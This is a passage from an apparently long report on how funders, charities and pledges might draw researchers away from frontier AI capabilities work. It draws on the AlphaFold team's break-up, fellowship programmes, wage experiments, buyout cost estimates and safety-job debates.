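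In late July 2026, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. According to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), the newspaper analysed recent staff changes and spoke to people who knew about them. It found that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors and that nearly a quarter of those it had employed full-time had left.

Zeki counted 13 departures among 29 authors, a much higher rate of 45%. The two figures may differ because some of the team went to Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that shares a parent with DeepMind. The Financial Times counted these people separately, while Zeki may count them as having left. Zeki may also include authors who never worked at DeepMind full-time.

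Jumper started his career at D. E. Shaw Research, a private institute that simulates proteins and is funded by a hedge fund's founder. Early in 2026, DeepMind moved him and his colleague Jonas Adler to Code Strike, a group that was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. So Jumper, who had led AlphaFold, was probably doing capabilities work several months before he joined Anthropic.

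DeepMind presents the break-up of its AlphaFold team as a change of method. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science research, said the company had given each project a concrete goal for nine years, but that "the strategy has evolved" (The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*). It now also builds systems on Gemini, its general model, to help with many kinds of science. Kohli denied that the science teams had changed direction and said they had widened their work.

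Many scientists outside DeepMind were not alarmed. In Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, John Moult, a biologist who co-founded the contest AlphaFold won in 2020, calls the decision "not surprising" because the team had done what it set out to do. Other researchers have reproduced and extended much of the work, and the public database is still online. DeepMind also told Randolph that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, so the team seems to have broken up gradually.

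An independent institute would have had no Code Strike group to move Jumper to. But AlphaFold led to a Nobel Prize about six years after it began, which is within the normal life of an FRO. An FRO with the same achievement might have closed by 2026, and Anthropic could then have hired its staff without persuading anyone to leave a job.

People who leave a large company may still work on capabilities. Jeff Dean left Google to start Discovery Loop, which he said would be free to make decisions that were not purely financial. But it aims to automate research in machine learning as well as in science and engineering, and Google's parent company is investing in it and supplying compute (Fortune (2026)).

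FROs could keep more of their people by planning for them as carefully as they plan for the technology. Paying 20 staff, each earning $200,000, for six months after an FRO closed would cost $2 million, or about 6% of a $35 million budget. This would give them time to find another job in science before they had to consider an offer from an AI lab. Convergent could also offer them jobs at its newer FROs, though this would work better for software engineers than for specialists in brain ultrasound.

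## Recruiting people for social purpose

A few months' pay between jobs gives a scientist time to look for other work, but the next research post will probably still pay less than an AI lab would. Charities and public services have always competed with richer employers for staff, and some of them attract very able people anyway. Economists have run experiments that changed a job's pay or its stated purpose to see who would apply.

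### Paying professionals to change careers

The School for Moral Ambition is a Dutch nonprofit that recruits mid-career professionals with the line "We'll pay you to quit your job and make a lasting impact." Its co-founder Rutger Bregman, a popular historian, thinks too many able people end up at firms such as McKinsey and Goldman Sachs.

The School for Moral Ambition's *Career Fellowships* describes a seven-month fellowship. Fellows spend the first month learning how to lobby and build coalitions, then work for six months at a charity, think tank or similar body that works on food, tobacco or taxes. They need at least five years' work experience, and a doctorate counts towards that.

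The first application form takes about an hour and a half. According to the School's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants who pass this stage record an interview, take a written test and talk to the programme's managers, and sometimes to a potential host organisation. The School says it looks for skills more than credentials. According to *Meet the Inaugural Cohort of the Moral Ambition Fellowships*, it deliberately chose some people for its first group who had not been lifelong idealists.

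A full-time fellow in Belgium now receives €4,000 a month before tax. The first round paid €3,600, according to a 2024 advertisement on the job site Idealist. Fellows in the US food programme have to raise the $70,000 for their own fellowship. Part-time fellows receive nothing from the School, and no fellow is guaranteed a job at the end.

*Two Years Ago, We Started a Movement. Here's Our Impact So Far* (2025) reports that the School received 1,403 applications in the two years to December 2025. Its first two groups had 22 and 16 fellows, so it accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. Its page *Follow our fellows* lists another 42 current fellows, 13 of them part-time or associate.

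Sixteen of the first 22 fellows were still working in their new fields about eight months after finishing. One had become director of the tobacco-control group that hosted her, and two had founded an organisation to press for stricter tobacco rules. At €3,600 a month, stipends for all 22 would have cost about €554,000, or roughly €35,000 for each person who stayed, not counting staff, training and selection.

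The School doesn't report what its fellows would have done otherwise. Some clearly changed direction, including people from Accenture and Porsche Consulting. But one current tax fellow was already a senior fellow at the think tank where the School placed him, and an associate fellow had spent twenty years in tobacco-control research. The School could learn more by following up with the finalists it narrowly rejected, since some may have moved into the same fields without its help.

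Two of the 42 current fellows had worked in AI. One did research at Google on how people use the systems that engineers design, and the other led AI product teams. Neither job was clearly capabilities work, so the School has probably recruited almost nobody from capabilities work so far. It recently added "AI in Europe" to its causes, arguing that Europe has less than 7% of the world's computing power and that whoever owns the computing power writes the rules. A fellow persuaded by that argument might well campaign for more European AI.

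The School also supports some work that leads towards technology companies. Three former fellows have founded an AI startup, UpSide, and current fellows and their hosts are trying out its software. The School also helps recruit for Founding to Give, a programme that trains people to start fast-growing technology companies if they promise to donate at least half of what they personally make above $900,000. Because most venture money goes to AI, some of those founders will probably build AI products.

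### Reaching students before the banks do

The School's newer programme, the *University Fellowship*, is for students, who are closer to the people frontier labs recruit. It gives third-year students at Harvard $15,000 to work for ten weeks at an organisation the School considers useful, with workshops and speakers beforehand and help finding a job after graduation. The School now recruits on a timetable similar to that of banks and consultancies, which sign up many American students in their second year of college for internships the summer after their third.

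For the first summer, 121 students applied for 12 places. Bregman (2026), in *If you've lost faith in this generation, watch this five-minute video*, says that 8% of all Harvard students in that year applied. Host organizations included Save the Children, a legal aid office in Florida, Pure Earth, which works on lead poisoning, and the coconut water company Vita Coco.

The School is adding twelve places each at Princeton, Brown, Vanderbilt and Stanford. Including Harvard, the program would then take 60 students a year and pay $900,000 in stipends, or $15,000 each. A student who took a Jane Street internship instead would earn about $57,000 in the same ten weeks. So some students will accept much less pay for a summer, but that is easier than accepting less for a career. The first fellows had not graduated by the end of 2026, so it is too early to know which jobs they will take.

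Bregman told Devex, a news site about international development, that he thinks people take jobs at prestigious firms more for status than for money. If he is right, a charity that made its own jobs prestigious could compete for them without matching the firms' pay, as Teach For America did for about two decades.

### How Teach For America made teaching prestigious

Teach For America trains graduates for only a few weeks, then places them in schools in poor areas for two years. The schools pay them as teachers. Many recruits could have had better-paid jobs, and few had planned to teach.

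Teach for America made an ordinary job look like an achievement by turning most people away. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that the program kept its acceptance rate at 15% even as the number of applicants changed. An employer who saw the name on a CV knew that the person had beaten strong competition. At Harvard, nearly a fifth of the class of 2011 applied, according to Times Higher Education's *Teach for America hits a turning point*.

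Selectivity works this way only if good people apply, and in time fewer did:

| Year | Applicants | New teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 57,226 | nearly 6,000 |
| 2015 | 44,181 | about 4,100 |
| 2016 | about 37,000 | – |
| 2022 | – | about 1,600 |
| 2025 | – | about 2,300 |

At a 15% acceptance rate, Teach For America would have made about 8,600 offers in 2013, and roughly 70% of the people offered a place accepted and became teachers. By 2015 that share had fallen to about 62%. Fewer people were also applying, although the programme was as selective as before.

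Teach For America's representatives blamed some of the decline on bad publicity from critics, who attacked its short training and accused it of taking jobs from experienced teachers. The programme had also cut back its recruiting after hundreds of qualified applicants ended up on waiting lists. In 2016 it decided to start approaching students in their second year of college (Education Week, 2016), but the number of new teachers kept falling. The pandemic made recruitment harder, but Chalkbeat's *As pandemic complicates recruitment, Teach For America’s incoming class expected to hit a 15-year low* describes the drop as part of a trend that had already lasted years.

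The economy probably mattered as well. Teach For America grew quickly after the 2008 financial crisis, when graduates had fewer alternatives, and shrank as companies began hiring again. Interest is now rising as junior office jobs get scarcer. Education Week (2025) reports that applications from final-year students at the colleges where Teach For America recruits rose by 28% in two years. Briefly's *Echoing the Great Recession, Gen Z graduates are pouring into education*, a summary of a Fortune article, puts the rise in new teachers at 43% over three years. The Fortune article (2026) quotes the programme's claim that leading a classroom is "the best first job in an AI-powered economy".

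This pattern is discouraging for anyone hoping to compete with frontier labs for recruits. Graduates may turn to teaching when they can't find office jobs, but those with lab offers have the kind of alternative that drew people away from Teach For America after 2013.

### What two years of teaching changed

The programme's admission threshold lets researchers measure how teaching affected people. In *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, Dobbie and Fryer (2015) surveyed people who applied between 2003 and 2007. In 2007 an interview score decided who got in, so they could compare applicants just above and just below the threshold, much as Ganguli did with the Soros grants. In earlier years admission depended on combinations of scores, which allowed a similar comparison.

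Those who served were later more likely to work in education, more racially tolerant, and more optimistic about what poor children could achieve. The results depend on who answered an online survey, and they apply to borderline applicants rather than the strongest ones, whom rival employers would most like to hire. But they suggest that some rejected applicants never found another way into education, and that the programme therefore added people to the field. The School for Moral Ambition has no such evidence about its fellows.

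Even a part-time trial of a job can draw people into it. Teach For America also runs a tutoring fellowship, Ignite, which has its own admission cut-off. *Tutor to Teacher Pipeline Brief* (2025) compares applicants on either side of that cut-off and finds that tutoring made men 22 percentage points more likely to apply to teach, more than double the effect on women. Among students of colour the increase was 19 points. All of them had already applied to tutor, so the effect would presumably be smaller for people with no interest in schools.

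### Does higher pay attract the wrong people?

A charity that raises its salaries risks attracting people who care mainly about the money. If they are also less committed to the work, higher pay could leave the charity with worse staff. However, a very low salary excludes people who care about the cause but have rent or student loans to pay.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, tested how pay affects who applies when the Mexican government was hiring about 350 people to work with some of the country's poorest communities. They randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to advertise a salary of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. Applicants took intelligence and personality tests and answered questions about their interest in public service.

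The higher salary attracted more capable applicants, and they were no less interested in public service. People offered the higher salary were also about 15 percentage points more likely to take the job. The researchers estimated a labour supply elasticity of around 2, meaning that a 1% rise in pay increased the number of people willing to do the job by about 2%. The experiment's rise of a third would therefore increase that number by about two-thirds.

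Both salaries were more than most people earned in those areas, so the government was already a fairly attractive employer. It did not have to compete with a company that paid several times as much.

Career prospects can raise the same worry as pay. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment run with the Zambian government as it recruited community health workers in 48 districts. In half of the districts, posters described the job as a way to serve the community. In the other half, they presented it as the first step in a health service career. The job and salary were the same everywhere. After they were hired, all the workers learned about the same career prospects, so any later difference in their work would reflect who had applied, not what they hoped to gain.

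On average, the career posters attracted applicants who were less concerned with helping others, but this difference was limited to the weaker applicants, whom the government mostly rejected. The people it hired through the career posters were more able than those hired through the service posters and cared just as much about their communities. They made 29% more home visits, and in the areas they served the share of underweight children fell by about a quarter.

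*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) describes an experiment in Uganda that varied what people heard about the likely earnings of village health promoters, a new job that combined health advice with selling medicines and other goods. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged the most socially motivated people, who took the money as a sign that the job did less for the community. Socially motivated promoters stayed longer and performed better.

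The difference may be due to what else applicants knew about the job. In Uganda nobody had done the job before, so the pay was one of the few clues to its purpose. Zambia's posters described a public health job either way, and the government could choose from many applicants. A charity with an established reputation can probably raise its pay without putting off people who believe in its work, especially if it also tests them for ability and commitment. A new organisation that offers AI researchers very high salaries may have to work harder to show that it isn't just another technology company.

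### What a good cause is worth in wages

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real data-entry company and advertised for staff in several American cities. They offered either $11 or $15 an hour, and in some advertisements they also said that the company did work for charities that helped disadvantaged children.

Mentioning the charities brought in 25% more applicants, about as many as raising the pay by 36%. It also attracted people who worked faster and made fewer mistakes. A company that both mentioned the charities and raised the pay gained more than the separate effects would suggest. That fits the Mexican and Zambian results better than the Ugandan one.

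Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, studied how much pay people ask for rather than how many apply. She hired freelancers for short jobs on two online marketplaces and told some of them about the employer's good works before they named a price. Those freelancers asked for less than others did for the same job. In one of the experiments, the best workers gave up the most pay, which is encouraging for a charity that wants exceptional people.

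But someone who bids low for an afternoon's work loses a few dollars and can charge the next client full price. A cause that attracts people at $11 an hour may also have less effect when the alternative is a life-changing sum. The biologists who accepted about a fifth less pay for scientific freedom were at least choosing between careers, though their offers differed far less than an AI researcher's might.

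### Which ingredients have evidence behind them

The programmes and experiments suggest that five things can make useful work attractive: decent pay, selectivity, able colleagues, visible results and a next step. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

The evidence is strongest for pay, because the Mexican experiment varied only pay. Higher pay probably matters most until people can afford the life they had expected. A consultant with a mortgage may be unable to accept €4,000 a month, however much she cares about tobacco. The School found that fewer people changed careers immediately than it had expected, and that pressure to "go all in" could overwhelm those who were still exploring.

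Selectivity helped make Teach For America famous, but nobody tested what would have happened if it had accepted more people. The programme declined after 2013 even though its acceptance rate didn't change, so rejecting people isn't enough by itself. A new programme also can't be meaningfully selective until strong candidates have a reason to apply.

Able colleagues are the least tested of the five. The School brings its fellows together regularly and counts the peer network as part of its offer, and Teach For America also recruits in cohorts. Economic theory predicts that talented people will gather in the same places. But none of these studies separates the effect of colleagues from other influences.

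The tutoring findings are the best evidence for the value of visible results, since tutors can watch a child learn to read. The School also tries to put fellows into live campaigns quickly. One fellow left a corporate job in Antwerp and within weeks was facing tobacco lobbyists in the Moldovan parliament, which later passed stricter laws. Much useful work is less dramatic, and an engineer who improves a hospital's records system may never meet a patient who benefits.

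The Zambian posters show that the prospect of a next career step attracts able people and needn't drive out committed ones. Providing that step is a weakness of the School's model. Its co-founder van Putten acknowledges in *Europe's biggest policy fights need more than politicians* that charities under financial pressure can't always hire the fellows they host, and that private firms can pay several times as much. The next step also has to lead to useful work. If two years in a prestigious programme made it easier for fellows to join a frontier lab, the programme would only postpone their capabilities work.

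### An engineer with a lab offer

None of these studies recruited people with a choice like that of an engineer who could earn $540,000 a year at an AI lab or $200,000 at a charity, building software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. The lab figure is about what Anthropic pays at mid-level.

If the charity's purpose were worth as much to her as a 36% raise, she would value its offer at $272,000, about half of the lab's. She would have to value the purpose at 170% of the charity's salary to make up the whole difference. But $200,000 is enough for a comfortable life, and she may care less about the next $340,000 than a Mexican applicant cared about another 1,250 pesos a month. The charity also needs only one engineer, so it can look for someone who values its purpose far more than the average applicant does.

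A bigger difference from the experiments is that the lab has a purpose too. The data-entry company with charitable clients competed with employers that offered only wages, but a lab may tell the engineer that its models will cure diseases. If she believes that, an appeal to her conscience could lead her to choose the lab. If she thinks the models are dangerous, the lab's purpose counts against it, and she may turn down its offer before the charity has mentioned pay.

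The lab also does well on the rest of the list. It rejects most applicants, employs people she admires and will let her see millions of people use what she builds. When she leaves, other employers will want her. The charity would have trouble beating any of this with a job advertisement, but it could borrow the tutoring programme's method and let her try the work first. Many graduates have a few months between accepting a job and starting it. If she spent ten of those weeks at a hospital with three other strong engineers, and the charity promised a permanent job to anyone who did well, she could compare that job with the lab's.

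Some of her colleagues in the trial would still go to the lab, and some of those who stayed would have turned the lab down anyway. To estimate how many people the trial itself kept away, the charity could identify more suitable candidates than it had places for, allocate the places at random and check a year later who in each group was working at a lab. If the trial raised the share who stayed away from 30% to 50%, the charity would need about 90 people in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting the effect. That is around 180 people with lab offers, nearly twice as many as all the fellows the School for Moral Ambition has listed since it began.

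## Paying AI researchers to do something else

A funder that can't find enough people for a job like the hospital's could pay researchers to stay out of capabilities work, whatever they did instead. A LessWrong contributor raised that possibility in 2021 but left the terms open. Later proposals are more specific, and enough information about lab pay is now public to estimate their cost.

### A contract to stay away

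A funder could pay a researcher a salary for three years on condition that she does no capabilities work. She could teach, write hospital software or do nothing. Trading firms already make a similar deal when they pay departing quants to sit out a non-compete period.

A trading firm only has to say which rivals a quant can't join. An AI contract would have to specify whether it covers the cases that troubled the job-seeker who replied to Soares, such as front-end work at OpenAI or ordinary engineering at Google. A list of forbidden employers would be easier to check than a list of forbidden tasks, but it wouldn't cover labs founded after the researcher signed.

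The funder probably couldn't rely on the courts either, because California largely prohibits non-competes and a judge there might refuse to enforce a promise to stay out of a lawful line of work. The practical remedy is to stop paying. The funder could hold back a large part of the money until the end, so that someone who joined a lab in the second year would lose it. But a lab that badly wanted to hire her could cover the loss. Fortune (2026) repeats a claim by OpenAI's Sam Altman that Meta had offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million.

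### The yearly bill for 1,000 people

According to the same Fortune article, labs compete hardest for fewer than 1,000 scientists who can build the most advanced language models. Paying 1,000 people would therefore be a serious attempt to slow the field, if the funder could recruit the right ones.

Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates from the company's stock-market prospectus that an average employee cost it $106,920 a month in the third quarter. For 1,000 people over a year, that comes to

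$106,920 × 12 × 1,000 ≈ $1.28 billion

The average covers sales and office staff as well as researchers. It also includes shares, which made up $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). OpenAI's figures give a higher estimate. *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (Shibu, 2026) reports base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for OpenAI's research scientists, based on federal filings. The average OpenAI employee also received about $1.5 million in shares in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

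| What the funder matches | Per person | 1,000 people for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's average staff cost without shares | about $450,000 | $0.45 billion |
| Anthropic's average staff cost | $1.28 million | $1.28 billion |
| An OpenAI research scientist's salary plus the average share award | $1.7–2.2 million | $1.7–2.2 billion |

The middle estimate is more than the Moscow centre for weapons scientists committed in its first fourteen years. If 90% of the 1,000 researchers would otherwise have stayed in capabilities work, and the labs replaced half of that 90%, the funder would achieve a net reduction of 450 capabilities researchers, at about $2.9 million per year for each.

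The price would probably rise once the scheme began. After Meta hired away OpenAI researchers, OpenAI signalled that it would raise pay for some employees, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars*. Anthropic could respond to a charity's offers in the same way. Its staff costs were only 15% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so it could raise everyone's pay by a fifth for about 3% of revenue. Fixed pay in a three-year contract could also quickly fall behind what AI companies offer. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites an estimate that DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each in 2014, roughly a quarter of Anthropic's current average.

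Some people have suggested buying the labs instead of paying their researchers to do other work. A group of very rich donors might conceivably have done this a few years ago, but investors valued Anthropic alone at $1.5 trillion in November 2026.

High pay doesn't reliably keep people in a job. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year.

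### Shares that raise the price of leaving

Labs pay much of a researcher's income in shares that vest, or become hers, in stages, commonly over four years. If she resigns early, she loses the shares that haven't vested. A researcher who joins with $4 million of shares and leaves after two years gives up $2 million at the original price, or $6 million if the shares have tripled in value. A funder that wanted to leave her no worse off would have to cover that loss on top of her salary.

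Most of Anthropic's staff have probably not been there long enough to own their shares outright. 杨 reports that the workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so at least four in five employees had worked there for less than two years. On a four-year vesting schedule, more than half of the shares the company gave them on joining would still be unvested.

The sums became very large when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) puts the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. A typical employee's holdings may be far from that average. If the total includes the seven co-founders, whose stakes are worth about $19.9 billion each, everyone else averages about $17.5 million. At least 400 early employees have $100 million or more, which also pulls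 the average up.

The sale may also make it easier for some people to leave. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and may sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Someone with $17.5 million in vested shares could by then have raised almost $8 million before tax, if the price held. She could afford to take the $200,000 job at the hospital charity, and a funder would not need to match her old pay. Palazzolo raised the possibility of departures in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published the day trading began. It is too soon to know whether many people will leave, but early 2027 looks like a good time to have other jobs ready.

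OpenAI has also sped up vesting for new employees to fend off recruiters. This makes its offers more attractive, but it means that new employees lose less if they leave.

Shares also give employees a reason to oppose a slowdown. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a LessWrong post, argues that if one lab stopped training more powerful models, its capabilities researchers would have less to do and could move to a rival that hadn't stopped. The post recommends warning staff early, giving them other projects and offering unhappy ones several years of paid leave. One commenter added that labs should pay people mainly in money that would keep its value during a pause, and another suggested buying back the shares staff already had.

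Buying back shares would have been much easier when Anthropic was small. At November's price, the staff's holdings were worth nearly three times the $81 billion the company raised in the sale. Another commenter objected to the whole plan, arguing that a lab that pays its researchers to sit idle gives up its lead while newcomers learn the same skills.

Some people leave without compensation. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned. A scheme that reimbursed people for equity they lost by leaving would have paid him even though he resigned without the money.

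### Labour hoarding, and who would qualify

A reader of Soares's post wanted safety organisations to hire on a massive scale and called the idea labour hoarding. Economists use the term for companies that keep workers through a slump to avoid having to rehire later. Under this proposal, a safety organisation would hire people before it had useful work for them, to keep AI labs from hiring them.

The cost depends on how many people count as capable. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion estimated that there are well over 10,000 ordinary AI researchers whom labs would treat as interchangeable. Hiring 10,000 of them at $300,000 each, including an office and computing, would cost $3 billion a year. They could still resign if a lab offered them a job, and people with little to do are more likely to accept.

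The main objection is that paying people not to do harm rewards anyone who threatens to do it, as a critic argued under Soares's post. The reader who had proposed the scheme replied that safety salaries could be slightly below what each person could earn elsewhere.

That reply works for someone who already has a lab offer. If a lab would pay an engineer $540,000 and a safety organisation offers her $500,000, she loses $40,000 by accepting, so she gains nothing by pretending to want the lab job. But even with the discount, someone who earns much less can still have a strong reason to become employable at a lab. If a programmer who earns $150,000 and has never trained a model spends a year learning how and gets the same lab offer, he qualifies for the $500,000 too.

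A funder could base eligibility on past work so that nobody enters AI research just to qualify. The Soros foundation, for example, paid Soviet scientists for papers they had already published. An AI scheme could likewise admit only people who had trained large models before it was announced, but it would then do nothing about people who entered the field later.

How much the incentive matters depends on how many people would respond to it. The proposer wondered how many people could become good enough for capabilities work but have no better option than exploiting the scheme. There are probably few, since anyone a lab wants to hire can usually find good work elsewhere. The larger risk may be that people train for a lab with the safety job in mind, then prefer the lab once they have its offer. Below-market pay also appeals most to employees who already have doubts, so the scheme may remove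 the most careful people from the lab.

The critic wanted more support for students and independent researchers in safety. People who have never considered capabilities work can get such support, so applicants don't have to seem likely to do that work. It would also help people who can't yet get a safety job and would otherwise learn their skills at an AI company.

### A million dollars for three months

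*Convincing All Capability Researchers*, also on LessWrong, proposes paying the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Anyone who produced a solution that experts in the field couldn't refute would receive another $100 million.

Under the proposal, the researchers are expected to fail. A researcher who had spent three months on the problem without progress would be more likely to tell colleagues that it was real and unsolved. The post suggests asking lab employees whether such a failure would change their minds. Asking them would cost little, and a funder should certainly do it first.

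The scheme would take a thousand researchers off capabilities work for three months, removing 250 years of work at a cost of $4 million per year. That is about three times the Anthropic figure, so the scheme makes sense only if it changes what people do afterwards.

According to the post's guess, everyone would accept except about twenty very highly paid people in industry. That is much less plausible now. A million dollars is still about three times what Anthropic spends on an average employee in three months, but someone with $100 million in shares has little need of it. Many university researchers would presumably still accept, but they are not the people closest to training frontier models.

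Commenters thought the prize would be hard to judge. A thousand clever people might each decide that they had solved the problem and argue that nobody could prove them wrong. One commenter recalled that Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both experts on alignment, could not agree on whether one approach was promising. Their suggestions included a panel whose majority vote would be final and a narrower problem with a clearer test. Neither would persuade researchers who didn't already respect the judges.

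Employers would also object. Labs have promised work to customers, and an ordinary employment contract doesn't allow someone to take three months off. One commenter proposed sending an eighth of the researchers at a time over two years, which would also let each group build on the last one's work. Others wanted to make the labs partners in the project. A sharper critic thought that any plan that could slow capabilities work would annoy lab executives, and that its supporters should accept this.

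A smaller version seems more sensible. One commenter thought doing the job well with the 50 most influential researchers might achieve more than doing it badly with a thousand. That would cost $50 million before the prize. Another suggested just talking to researchers, which would be cheaper. He thought ten hours of conversation would give him a good chance of convincing someone who hadn't thought much about the subject, but doubted anything would convince committed sceptics. Spending ten hours each with 1,000 people would take one person about five years of full-time work. It would be hard to get busy researchers to agree to ten hours, and the offer of a million dollars would at least get their attention.

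The post admits that its plan could backfire by convincing more people that advanced AI is close and worth racing to build.

### A pledge that depends on everyone else

In May 2026, another LessWrong post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed a pledge that involves no payment. A researcher who stops alone gives up income and changes little, so each would promise to stop only if enough others did. Once at least *N* employees at every frontier lab had signed, the pledge would commit them to stop working on advancing models for at least *K* months. The post leaves both numbers open and proposes surveying lab employees to find out if any version would attract signatures.

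Lab employees would sign a pledge to stop capabilities work, using their real names on a secure website. The site would verify where they worked, keep their names secret and publish only a running total for each lab, without identifying the lab. If every lab reached a set number of signatures, the site would publish the names of everyone who had signed. The signatories could then take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research.

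The idea draws partly on the example of biologists who agreed to stop working towards "mirror life", artificial organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. Most people at a frontier lab would have to give up their job, whereas those biologists gave up one line of research.

The suggested list has seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring all seven protects signatories from handing the lead to a rival, but makes the pledge hard to trigger. If each lab independently had a 70% chance of reaching the threshold, the chance of all seven reaching it would be about 8%. Dropping the two Chinese labs would raise that to about 17%, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign.

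The funder would pay nothing, but the signatories would lose a lot of money. If 100 people at each lab stopped work for six months, and each gave up Anthropic's average compensation, together they would lose about $450 million. A strike fund that replaced only the part not paid in shares would need roughly $160 million. The fund couldn't replace a visa, and foreign researchers on the common H-1B work visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. Chinese researchers might face consequences worse than unemployment.

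Little would hold people to the promise. Publishing the names would shame anyone who carried on as usual, but outsiders couldn't tell whether a signatory who still came to the office was doing only safety research. Before publishing the names, the site also has to confirm that each person works at a lab without alerting the lab, and the post concedes that there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address.

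A commenter suggested that progress might depend mostly on computing power and data, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The author replied that labs still need their researchers, but agreed that a walkout might soon have little effect. The commenter also estimated that the labs he trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year's pause would need people at xAI to join.

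The letter that lab employees signed in July shows that many of them are concerned. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than losing half a year's pay, and a survey would show how many would go that far. Governments might learn something even from a pledge that never took effect, since a low total would weaken the argument that the industry can restrain itself.

Anthropic takes a similar position as a company. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. In the same filing, Anthropic describes AI that helps build better AI as central to its business and warns that it will lose to competitors without such AI.

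### Safety research as a destination

Safety research is the alternative people usually suggest to capabilities researchers, because it uses the same skills and addresses the worry that might make them leave. But it has had too few jobs for the people who want them. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written in 2023 by a founder of Apollo Research, then a new safety organisation, assumed that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment and guessed that there were two to twenty suitable candidates for every place. The low figure is for people who could contribute within a month, and the high one is for those who would need up to half a year and a good mentor.

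The founder based these figures on impressions from hiring, not a count, and had an obvious interest in the conclusion. But other evidence from the field's early years also suggests that places were scarce. One recruiter recalled that the training course MLAB accepted about 30 of 500 applicants, and that another, AI Safety Camp, accepted about 40 of 200. Training programmes have grown quickly since, which helps newcomers but also produces more candidates for permanent jobs.

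The essay argues that little would be lost even if half of the new organisations failed, because many of the people they hired would otherwise contribute nothing to safety and some might join capabilities teams. It suggests that funders offer each group of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 for a year. That has to cover computing and office space as well as salaries, so most recruits would earn far less than an OpenAI research scientist's base salary, even without counting any shares the scientist receives.

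At those prices, the $1.28 billion needed to match Anthropic's pay for 1,000 people would support between 4,300 and 12,800 safety researchers for a year. If only one in ten would otherwise have done capabilities work, the money would still draw away 430 to 1,280 people, comparable to the buyout, and would also fund research. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for safety organisations. Their recruits would mostly be beginners, whom a lab can replace more easily than its leading scientists, and nobody could usefully employ thousands of them straight away.

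Critics of rapid expansion say that the field lacks good research plans and experienced people to supervise newcomers. The Apollo founder replies that people learn to lead research by doing it, and that a new group can start by repeating or extending other people's work. This reply is reasonable for a team of five with modest funding, but less so for the tenfold expansion every two years that the essay also discusses.

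A safety organisation can also end up doing capabilities work. OpenAI received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy, which hoped to reduce the risks of AI, and became a leading frontier lab. According to the essay, however, training models near the frontier cost so much, even in 2023, that an organisation with less than about $50 million couldn't do it. A small group can still publish something that labs find useful, or lose its best people to them. The founder accepts that labs could hire away almost anyone, since they offer more money, compute and prestige.

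### Safety jobs inside the labs

Many of the best-paid safety jobs are at frontier labs, and people who worry about AI disagree about whether to recommend them. 80,000 Hours has advertised such jobs and argues that technical safety research at a lab can be valuable. It also thinks even a non-safety role there can be the best next step for some people.

One critic complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed jobs in IT support, product management and prompt engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which help the companies grow. The organisation removed one engineering job that looked too close to capabilities work and kept most of the others. The critic also argued that safety teams make labs look responsible, which helps the labs attract idealistic engineers and resist stricter rules.

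A safety job at a lab keeps someone out of capabilities work if she would otherwise have taken a capabilities job there. She gets the pay, the compute and the colleagues she wanted, and no nonprofit could have offered all three. But if she would otherwise have joined a university or a small safety organisation, the job puts her one internal transfer away from capabilities work. DeepMind's decision to move John Jumper from protein research to AI coding shows how easily a company can make that change. Her research may also make the lab's models more useful, as training on human feedback did.

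Plans to move into safety work later can stall. The job-seeker who commented on Soares's post considered joining an AI company as an engineer and switching to safety after gaining experience. By then he might have a mortgage, a promotion and two years of unvested shares, which could make switching harder.

Evan Hubinger's position shows why the question is hard to settle from individual cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that when Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, he also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Someone who favours lab safety jobs would say that this is why Anthropic needs him. A critic would reply that his presence makes it easier for the company to continue without a plan.

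Better evidence would come from asking new safety staff which other offers they had, then checking what they were doing three years later. Labs could reduce the risk themselves by promising not to move safety researchers to capabilities work without their consent, and by paying them more in cash and less in shares, so that those who lost confidence in the company could afford to leave.

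## Whether fewer researchers would slow AI

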